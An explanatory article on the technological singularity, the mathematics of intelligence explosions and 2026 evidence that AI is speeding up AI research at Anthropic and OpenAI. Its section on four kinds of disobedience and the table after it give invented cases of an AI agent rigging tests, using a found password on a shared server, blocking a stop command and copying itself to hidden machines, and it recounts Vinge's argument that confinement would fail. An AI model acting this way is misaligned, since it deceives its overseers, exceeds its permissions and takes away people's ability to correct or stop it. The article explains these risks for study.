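# The Technological Singularity, AI That Stops Obeying, and Human Survival

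## What the singularity is, and what it means for an AI to stop obeying

The technological singularity is a hypothesised period of technological change too fast or too strange for people to predict or steer. Most writers who expect one think artificial intelligence (AI) will cause it. In their view, AI systems will become good enough at research to help build better AI systems, which will help build still better ones, until human researchers can no longer keep up. Many of these writers also fear that AI systems would stop doing what people tell them during this process, and some doubt that humanity would survive that.

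The fear combines a claim about the pace of change with a claim about obedience, and neither implies the other. A program can do something its owner forbade even if it is no cleverer than last year's and progress isn't speeding up. Progress could also accelerate sharply while every machine did exactly as its owner wished. The word "steer" in the definition refers to the course of events, which people can lose control of even when each machine obeys. Nobody steers the world economy, for example, though most employees do roughly what their employers ask. Whether a singularity would in practice bring disobedient AI is therefore a matter for argument and evidence.

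An *intelligence explosion* is a sharp acceleration of AI progress that begins when AI systems build better AI systems. *Recursive self-improvement* is the feedback loop behind it, in which each system helps build a more capable successor that does the same. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes the singularity as the hypothesised end state, the explosion as the process that leads there, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism that drives it. The paper calls self-improvement recursive only when a system raises its own capacity to improve. A chess program that gets stronger by playing against itself doesn't qualify, because it gets better at chess but not at improving.

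The *generation time* is how long the loop takes to get from one system to its improved successor. It depends on what the AI has to improve. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* predicts the shortest delays where new software is enough and the longest where somebody must build new chip factories. The far end of the process is *superintelligence*, an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task.

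### From Turing to Chalmers

Worries about obedience are older than the modern idea of a singularity. In 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing considered both machines cleverer than people that stay under human control and ones that do not. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes his remark that people might keep thinking machines "in a subservient position", for instance by cutting the power at strategic moments, but that the human species would still feel humbled. In a gloomier passage from the same year, which *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes in a timeline of early ideas, Turing thought that machines would soon outstrip human powers and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

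The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime code-breaking, proposed the mechanism in a lecture for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He argued that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought this might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it, and that the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". Good (1962) was more optimistic in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, where he imagined robots that take orders from people and hoped for a single great "oracle" under the control of the United Nations.

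I. J. Good (1965) then made a widely quoted argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" result. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

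The definition doesn't depend on that proviso. By Good's reasoning, the explosion follows whether or not the machine is docile, and docility only determines whether people can safely leave the inventing to it. The condition is also awkward to meet, because Good proposed to get the method of control from the machine itself. People would have to trust its advice before they knew how to make it trustworthy.

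Later writers have often dropped the proviso. David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) and the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, both end their quotation of Good just before it. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, by the documentary film-maker James Barrat, includes it and reports how Good's view changed. Good's paper had opened with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In a biographical note of 1998, he said he now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing a machine takeover. Good thus came to expect the loss of control he had first treated as a danger to avoid, but he never made it part of the definition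 of an intelligence explosion.

The word "singularity" has a separate origin. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technology and "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, cites the remark in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) but thinks von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge calls superhuman intelligence "the essence" of the singularity, which he describes as the point at which existing models of the future become useless. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

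Vinge comes closest to making loss of control part of the definition of the singularity. He writes that, from the human point of view, the change would be a runaway "beyond any hope of control", and that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. But he argues separately that control would fail, which he would not need to do if it were true by definition. He argues against physical confinement by imagining a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers. Over years of his own time, the prisoner would hit on "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Vinge also argues against relying on rules built into the machine's mind, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and people would favour the rivals.

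In his second argument, Vinge concedes that an obedient superhuman machine is possible, but says that people competing with one another would pass it over. Two of the four routes to superhuman intelligence that he lists, close links between people and computers and biological improvement of the human brain, do not need a separate AI that could disobey. He calls physical extinction "one possibility", and in the best case he can imagine, humans become their own successors.

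Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) popularized the word, focuses on the accelerating pace of technological change. He defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life is permanently transformed, and he expects people to merge with their machines. He predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and repeated both dates in 2024. The book discusses the dangers of advanced technology, but disobedient AI is a side issue in it. Accepting Kurzweil's forecasts of technological growth doesn't commit a reader to any view on whether machines will obey people.

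Chalmers distinguishes a loose sense of "singularity" (ever faster change with unpredictable consequences) from a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He settles on a core sense between them, Good's intelligence explosion. He argues in three steps that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human; soon after that, AI+, more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and soon after that, AI++, as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. By "soon" he means within decades, and he allows centuries for the first step. Each step holds only in the absence of "defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war or a decision to stop.

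None of those steps mentions obedience. Chalmers lists an end to the human race among the potential dangers of an explosion and a cure for all known diseases among the potential benefits. He treats the choice between such outcomes as a further problem. According to the abstract of *The Singularity*, constraints on the design of AI might be part of the answer. Chalmers counts 26 commentaries on that paper in *The Singularity: A Reply*. About twelve dealt mainly with whether AI or a singularity would come at all, and only three with how best to manage one.

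### Three meanings of one word

By then, people were using "singularity" for several different theses. In an essay for MIRI (2007), its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people were conflating three of them, and gave each a modest core claim and a strong claim.

*Accelerating change* is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. In its strong form, the claim is that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict fairly precisely when particular inventions will arrive.

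Yudkowsky calls Vinge's position the *event horizon* school. Human brains have produced all progress so far, and this school holds that once something smarter takes over, the future will become stranger than most science fiction. The strong version claims that nobody can predict that future at all. Yudkowsky illustrates this with IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue. To know where it will move, one would have to play at its level.

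The third thesis, and the one Yudkowsky defends, is Good's *intelligence explosion*. Its core claim is the feedback loop already described. In the strong version, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until the process reaches physical limits.

Yudkowsky observes that the core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, extending today's hardware trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both the claim that the future becomes unpredictable once such AI arrives and the claim that progress would then outpace those trends.

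None of the three amounts to disobedience. The event horizon comes nearest, because an unpredictable machine can seem out of control, but a machine can be unpredictable and still obey. Deep Blue's programmers could not have predicted its next move in a hard position, yet it played chess to win, as they had built it to do. An AI can also disobey predictably, for example by cheating in the same way every time.

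In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", and described the transition as part of one exponential curve with no single tipping point. His description fits what Yudkowsky calls accelerating change. An intelligence explosion and a loss of human control over AI are separate claims, and each would need its own evidence.

### Four ways of not doing as one is told

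Good recalled a cliché from the computing symposia of his day, that a computer will do only what its programmers have told it to do, except when it goes wrong. He already found it less convincing in 1962, when programs had begun to play draughts and prove theorems. It no longer holds, because developers train a modern AI instead of writing out its behaviour line by line. They adjust a vast number of internal settings until its output scores well, and other people then give it instructions in ordinary language. Such a system can run without any fault and still not do what somebody asked.

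An AI can "aim at" or "refuse" something without having feelings. Good answered the objection that machines cannot have motives by saying that homing missiles already behave as if they do, though he added that machines might turn out to feel pleasure and pain. An AI could also disobey without resentment. Writers at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) dismissed the spontaneous "robot rebellion" as science fiction. They saw the danger in indifference, since an AI might use the scarce resources people need to live for other purposes.

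Four different kinds of behavior can look like an AI "no longer doing what it is told". Suppose an engineer gives an order to an AI *agent*, a system that acts on a computer by itself, running programs and editing files. The order is to make a program pass the tests it currently fails, touch nothing outside the program's folder, and stop at six o'clock.

The agent might ignore what she said, for example by rewriting the user manual and leaving the tests failing. This is the most obvious kind of disobedience and usually the least alarming, because anyone who looks can see that the job isn't done.

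The AI might instead follow her words against their intent, by altering the tests so that they pass whatever the program does, and leave the program broken. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an AI scores well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the task that people meant. This is harder to catch, because the list of passed tests she would normally check looks right.

Or the agent repairs the program properly, but does it by using a password it found elsewhere on the network to change a server that other teams share. It has given her the result she wanted but gone beyond what she allowed. This can look like diligence to someone who isn't watching closely, which is one reason people may tolerate it until something breaks.

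At six o'clock the engineer sends the command to stop, and the agent blocks it, or starts a copy of itself on another machine and carries on. The agent lacks *corrigibility*, the willingness to let people correct it, retrain it or switch it off. This failure is especially serious because people can fix the others, such as an ignored instruction or a rigged test, only as long as the system lets them. One reason to expect resistance is that staying in operation is an *instrumental goal*, something an agent pursues because it helps with almost any other aim, though the strength of that reason is disputed.

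Corrigibility differs from *alignment*, the degree to which an AI aims at what its developers or users intend. If a corrigible AI has slightly wrong aims, its developers may need only to retrain it. But when an AI doesn't accept correction, even aims that seem good are a risk, because nobody could correct the AI if those aims turned out to be wrong.

Refusing a harmful order is disobedience too. If the engineer's manager tells the agent to forge a safety certificate and it declines, it has disobeyed him, and most people would be glad. Developers deliberately train AI systems to turn down some requests, so an AI that refuses a user may be obeying its developer. Whether it is obeying therefore depends on whose instructions are meant. There is still a useful distinction between refusing a task and refusing correction. An agent that declines to forge the certificate but lets its owners retrain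 it or shut it down leaves the final decision to people.

A single blocked stop command is not a catastrophe, since an engineer can still unplug the machine. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. *Disempowerment* means that humanity is alive but no longer decides its own future. Loss of control could lead to disempowerment or extinction, but each of those steps needs its own argument.

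### Pace and obedience together

An AI that disobeyed its developers by refusing to design its successor could slow the intelligence explosion and hold back a singularity. Good noted in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself by designing a much better one, and suggested that people let it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Chalmers includes a decision by intelligent systems not to create successors among his defeaters.

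The table below combines the two questions and gives an invented scenario for each combination. "Fast" means that AI systems do most of the work of building their successors and each generation takes little time; "slow" means that human researchers still set the pace. Obedience does not guarantee safety, since an obedient AI will carry out a tyrant's orders as readily as a doctor's. People can also survive a disobedient AI if it is weak enough for them to contain.

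| | AI does what people tell it | AI stops doing what people tell it |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress** | A laboratory's AI designs a better successor every few weeks. When the staff order a three-month halt to test the newest one, every system stops, and work resumes only on their word. | A laboratory's AI designs a better successor every few weeks and gives each one aims that the staff never chose. When they order a halt, copies keep running on computers the staff do not know about. |
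| **Slow progress** | Engineers need two years to build each new model. A hospital uses the current one to draft treatment plans, and it revises them whenever a doctor objects. | Engineers need two years to build each new model. An electricity company's agent blocks a stop command in order to finish a job, and technicians cut its power and repair the fault the next day. |

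## How AI that builds AI could speed up its own progress

A laboratory could get a better AI every few weeks, as in the upper row of that table, only if each system sped up the work on the next one. Economists and computer scientists have modeled when this would happen. The best-known model is a single equation, in which progress either keeps accelerating or slows down, depending on which of two exponents is larger.

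### One turn of the loop

Suppose a laboratory has an AI that can do everything its research staff do, and runs many copies of it at once. Some copies propose changes to how the laboratory trains its models, others write the code and test the changes on small models, and others compare the results and decide which changes to keep. The laboratory then trains a new model with those changes, tests it, and replaces the old model with it.

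If the new model can do the same research with half the computing power (or "compute"), the laboratory can run twice as many copies on the machines it already owns. If the new model is more capable instead, each copy does better research. Either way, the laboratory starts the next round of the loop with more research capacity.

That workforce could be very large from the start. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They estimate that OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do what a human researcher does in a working day. That is equivalent to 20 million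 researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. If the estimate of tokens per working day is off by a factor of ten either way, the number is between 2 million and 200 million. The calculation assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models, which nobody can know yet.

Hiring 20 million researchers would be a one-time increase. A feedback loop exists only if the workforce grows because of its own output. Older technologies had some feedback of this kind. For example, better chips run better chip-design software. Chan and colleagues think AI may do a larger share of the work of building its next generation than earlier technologies did.

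Ord (2026) describes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* how widely generation times vary. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. An AI can rewrite its own *scaffold*, the program that supplies it with instructions and tools, in seconds. Most of the mathematical work is therefore about software, specifically what would happen if a laboratory automated its research without adding chips.

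### The equation behind the forecasts

The economist Charles Jones published the standard model in 1995 to explain growth in ordinary economies, where people do the research. In the notation that Ord uses, it reads:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

For AI research, A is the quality of the software, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.

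The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling them makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. Economists call this the "stepping-on-toes" effect.

The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas become to find once researchers have found the easy ones. Economists call this effect "fishing out". If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate of A drops by about a quarter each time A doubles. According to Jones, technology has kept growing despite this because the population, and with it the supply of researchers, has grown too.

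AI changes where the researchers come from. Let C be the compute that a laboratory devotes to research, and let A measure how efficiently the software uses it. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so if AI does all the research:

L = CA

Putting CA in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A turns the speed of improvement into a percentage growth rate:

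(dA/dt) / A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

Better software now raises the growth rate by adding researchers and lowers it by using up easy ideas. The size of the first effect depends on λ and the size of the second on β. If λ is larger than β, growth accelerates even though the laboratory buys no more chips. If the two are equal, A grows at a constant percentage rate, and if β is larger, the growth rate falls.

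The letter r has two meanings in this literature. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), use it for the ratio λ/β, the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes Eth and Davidson, do the same. Ord uses r for the whole exponent on A, which is 1+λ−β. Both quantities exceed 1 when λ is greater than β, so either one shows whether growth accelerates, but their values can differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, for example, r is 1.5 for Eth and Davidson and 1.2 for Ord.

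With those invented values, the growth rate is proportional to A^0.2, so each time A doubles, the rate rises by about 15% and the next doubling takes about 13% less time. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 0.87 years, the third 0.76, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take about 7.7 years in total. If β is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last.

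| With λ = 0.6 and a first doubling of one year | β = 0.4 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 42 months |
| Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Time for twenty doublings (about a millionfold) | 7.2 years | 20 years | 101 years |
| Time for all doublings | 7.7 years | no limit | no limit |

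The three columns start out alike. The second doubling takes about ten months in the first column and about fourteen in the last, a gap that anyone measuring real AI progress could easily miss. By the twentieth doubling, the total times differ by more than ninety years. Even in the last column, progress never stops and AI keeps helping with it, but each improvement contributes less to the next one.

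The model is simplified in that A measures only efficiency, so it describes a growing number of equally clever researchers. Ord suggests "labour explosion" as a more exact name, and says that modelling an *intelligence* explosion remains an open task. Ho and Whitfill (2025) make the same criticism in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, noting that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably have little effect on the world. An AI that could also make itself cleverer would have an extra way to speed up progress, so Ord thinks the efficiency model may be something like a lower bound.

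The other simplification is the step L = CA, which counts every running copy as a researcher who does the assigned work. Copies that idled, cheated on their experiments or pursued their own projects would use compute and add nothing to L. Because the model leaves out such behavior, it cannot show whether acceleration would make AI less obedient.

### A year's progress in five weeks

A forecast requires estimates of the real exponents rather than invented values. Chan and colleagues use estimates from Ho and Whitfill, who studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. For each field, Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort and compared its growth with the growth in software efficiency. Their central estimates of λ/β range from 1.2 to 1.9, so all three fields are above the threshold for explosive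 growth.

Chan and colleagues then calculate what such values would mean after full automation. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. The difference of 0.39 means that each doubling of software quality raises the pace of progress by about 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Software quality must double about 8.5 times for the pace to rise tenfold. A laboratory would then need only about five weeks to make the progress that now takes it a year. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how fast software progress alone improves the efficiency of training. Rounding up to nine doublings, they calculate that the tenfold rise would take about 17 months.

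The scenario starts only once AI does all the research, and it assumes that the exponents stay constant through several hundredfold gains in efficiency and that nothing else slows progress. On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's speed, so it leaves out any jump from the arrival of millions of new researchers.

An average λ of 1.40 is also unusually high. In Jones's model, as Ord presents it, λ is at most 1, because extra researchers get in one another's way. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Halving both exponents would bring λ down to a more typical 0.7 without changing the ratio λ/β, so the conclusion that growth accelerates would still hold. But the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months instead of 17, because the timing depends on the difference between the exponents. The forecast of a year and a half is therefore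 less certain than the estimate of r on which it rests.

That estimate is very uncertain. Ho and Whitfill consider it 90% likely that the true value for language models is between about 1.1 and 3.2. The equivalent ranges for the other two fields are about 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, which include many values at which the loop fades.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their data are weak. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which are standard in today's language models but owe much to computer vision. They suspect that a wider count of research effort would show slower growth, which would raise r. Chan and colleagues describe an error whose correction would lower it. Compute grew quickly over the same years, and some gains that look like better software appear only on large machines. The Transformer, the design behind modern language models,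 brings large gains at high compute but fairly small ones at low compute. A laboratory relying on software alone might therefore find progress harder than the historical figures suggest. A shortage of compute for experiments could stop the loop outright. When Ho and Whitfill make a rough correction for this, all their estimates of r fall below 1.

A model of the whole economy may also not apply at all. Jones wrote it for research effort and productivity that grow by a few percent a year, and an intelligence explosion would multiply both many times over. The equation does not limit how much research people or machines can do in parallel. Ho and Whitfill observe that, taken literally, it would let an unlimited number of brilliant researchers make unlimited progress almost at once, when in reality they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

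Because so much is uncertain, the five-week figure is best read as an illustration. The estimates show that a software-driven explosion is consistent with the available data, but they can't show that one is likely. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and in places indirect.

### Why progress in rounds cannot reach infinity

In the first column of the table, infinitely many doublings fit into 7.7 years. Mathematicians call this a singularity because the curve exceeds every finite value before a particular date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Most suppose that the equation will describe progress well for a while and then stop fitting. Ord shows that the equation makes singularities look easier to reach than they are, even before physical limits are considered.

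A laboratory has to finish a new model, or at least a new tool, before it can use an improvement. Progress therefore comes in rounds, and a better idea in the middle of a round doesn't speed anything up until the round ends. A formula with dA/dt misses this delay because it treats improvement as continuous, with every tiny gain in A immediately speeding up the next.

For example, suppose that A rises by its own square in each round. Starting from 2, it goes to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and passes three million in the fourth round. The continuous version with the same starting point (dA/dt = A², with time counted in rounds) reaches infinity halfway through the first round. When growth happens in rounds, A is finite after every round, and if each round takes the same time, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period. Under those conditions, no rule for the size of the improvements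 can produce a singularity.

AI could speed up its own progress if each round of improvement took less time than the last. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AIs doing the research behind Moore's law, the long-running trend for computing speed to double about every two years. Because the AIs would run on the computers they improved, each doubling would make them twice as fast and halve the time they needed for the next. If one doubling took 2 years, the next would take 1 year, then half a year, then a quarter. These times add up to 4 years, by which point the computers would be infinitely fast.

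Ord likes the example because it makes the generation time explicit, but he thinks the real-world obstacles are large. Sustaining Moore's law has required ever more researchers and money, and a factory can make a new generation of chips only so quickly. Eth and Davidson explored a software version, in which each AI makes training its successor a little faster, but they don't claim this could go on forever either.

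From such cases Ord derives a theorem. Write Tₙ for the length of round n and ΔAₙ for the improvement it brings. Progress has a mathematical singularity if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

- The times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the *Zeno condition*, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes concern infinitely many steps in a finite time.
- The improvements ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to more than any finite number. This is the *boundlessness condition*.

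Even if each round is shorter than the last, infinitely many rounds may not fit into a finite time. If the first takes a year, the next half a year, the next a third of a year and so on, then ten rounds take about 3 years, a thousand take about 7.5, and a million take about 14. The total grows without limit, so the laboratory never completes infinitely many rounds. Solomonoff's rounds shrink much faster, since each takes half as long as the one before.

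Meeting one of the two conditions doesn't make up for failing the other. Ord describes a loop in which each round multiplies A by 2^A, an almost unimaginable rate of improvement, but which has no singularity because the rounds shrink as slowly as in the series just described. Another loop does reach a singularity, even though its improvements are small and keep shrinking in proportion to 1/n, because its rounds shrink very slightly faster, in proportion to 1/n^1.01. In Ord's model, whether the curve becomes infinitely steep depends almost entirely on how quickly the rounds shrink.

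This is why he insists on measuring the generation time separately from the doubling time, which depends on both how long a round takes and how much it achieves. In the five-week scenario, for example, progress at ten times today's pace would double software efficiency about every two weeks. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. If every gain had to wait for a three-month training run, each new model would have to be about a hundred times as efficient as its predecessor to keep up that pace. Laboratories might avoid the wait by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, or by making the training itself more efficient. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either method can go.

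Ord's argument allows for dramatic acceleration. If each round brings a larger *percentage* gain than the last and the rounds don't get longer, growth is faster than exponential, and he regards such growth, without a singularity, as the normal case for work done in rounds. His argument also makes warning signs harder to interpret. If some measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the growth rate could keep rising by the same amount every month forever without producing a singularity, Ord points out, though someone using the economists' equation might conclude that one was coming. Measurements over a limited period can be evidence for or against an explosion, but they aren't conclusive unless the form of the equation is already known.

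### Where the curve would flatten

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are very short, such as an AI rewriting its own scaffold, but each covers a small part of what makes an AI good at research. Rewriting the scaffold around an unchanged model would probably bring a few gains and then no more. More important loops involve training runs, experiments or factories, and each probably has a minimum length.

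If the generation time has such a floor, and each round improves A by a fixed percentage, Ord expects an explosion to pass through phases. At first, A grows exponentially at a rate set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. This explosive phase ends when the rounds reach their minimum length. A then grows exponentially again, at a faster rate set by machines. Finally, improvements become harder to find, and A levels off.

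As an invented example, suppose that each round doubles A, that a round takes a year with human researchers, and that automation can cut this to a month but no further. A would go from doubling once a year to doubling twelve times a year, growing about 4,000-fold each year until the levelling-off began. If each round instead added a fixed amount, A would rise in a straight line once the rounds stopped getting shorter.

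Ord lists several possible ceilings that could determine how high the plateau would be. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even an ideal reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game in which the other side had a big enough advantage, and might find some chaotic systems impossible to predict. Resources set a lower ceiling, because the solar system has one star and expansion beyond it would be slow. Even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of what some other kind of program could do with the same chips. Training data may lack whole areas of human knowledge that nobody has written down. Progress could also stall before reaching any of these ceilings because of some weakness in the AI that started it.

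Ord sees no need to assume that an explosion would end only at the highest of these ceilings. Writers on the subject sometimes do assume this, and so they reason about the result as if it were all-knowing or perfectly rational. Two explosions could also end at different levels if one started from a better design.

Even a curve that does rise to infinity might mean less than it seems to, depending on what it measures. Engineers often rate a system by the average time it runs before it makes a mistake. If an AI's success rate on some set of tasks reached exactly 100%, that average would become infinite, even though the AI had only achieved a perfect score. Ord applies this point to the "time horizon" published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of the tasks, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. If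 it were infinite, the model would never fail at the kinds of computer work in the test, however long the job, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning from experience.

None of this makes a fast loop safe, as Ord warns at the end of his paper. AI could make progress ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve. People would then have to cope with a decade's worth of AI progress every year.

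## Whether the speed-up is happening

Progress at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has become about twice as fast since late 2025, and AI seems to be the main reason. Outside researchers reached that estimate in November 2026 after studying the company's internal data. It is the best evidence so far that AI speeds up AI research. But an intelligence explosion requires the pace to keep rising, and a single doubling doesn't show that it will.

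### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its research AI performs, introduced in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

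Claude can count as leading a task that someone else chose. If an engineer asks Claude to find out why a training run crashed and then reviews the fix, that could count as AL4. At AL5, Claude would have to notice the problem, decide what to do about it, and test and install the fix by itself. Anthropic compiled the index from its own Slack messages and other work records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

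OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim also rests on the company's own measurements. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been below the human one. Running time is a poor guide to results, however, because it includes any time agents spend repeating failed attempts.

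OpenAI also found that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

An independent test found a similar gap between carrying out research and judging it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The test covered only two cases, and developers have since released stronger models, so the shortcomings it found in mid-2026 may not be permanent.

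### Two years of progress in one

A laboratory could hand much of its work to AI without progressing any faster, so METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the pace of progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, had access to data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

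The researchers used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Their main result, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years' worth of progress in one.

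METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though Infobae notes that this number is very uncertain. If the estimate is correct, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI, instead of 1.9 times.

The true speed-up could be smaller. METR's overall range for well-specified tasks is 1.3 to 3. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown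 Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

METR has some independence from Anthropic. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. In May, METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic report for not adequately supporting its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because a staff survey was too small and loosely framed to show much. METR was similarly cautious about the polls it saw in the autumn, in which employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive.

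Earlier estimates were lower than METR's 1.9. In September 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical report accompanying the model) reported no sustained doubling of the company's pace. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the card's estimated speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, so the three numbers do not show that progress accelerated further during the autumn. Thezvi concedes that, based on the released models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump, at the model called Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate.

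Also in September, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback from AI into AI research was "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining loop. METR's later finding is compatible with that, because a new tool can double the pace of research once without making the next improvement arrive any sooner.

### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the research

Anthropic's engineers each produce about eight times as much code as they used to, according to The Decoder, though it is unclear how much their real productivity has risen. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company can now generate code faster than its staff can review it. Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts take up nearly all the time.

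Suppose writing code used to take half of a research project's time, and AI makes coding eight times as fast. The project then takes 56% of the original time, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, research would go only twice as fast. This could explain why staff feel many times more productive when their company's progress has only doubled.

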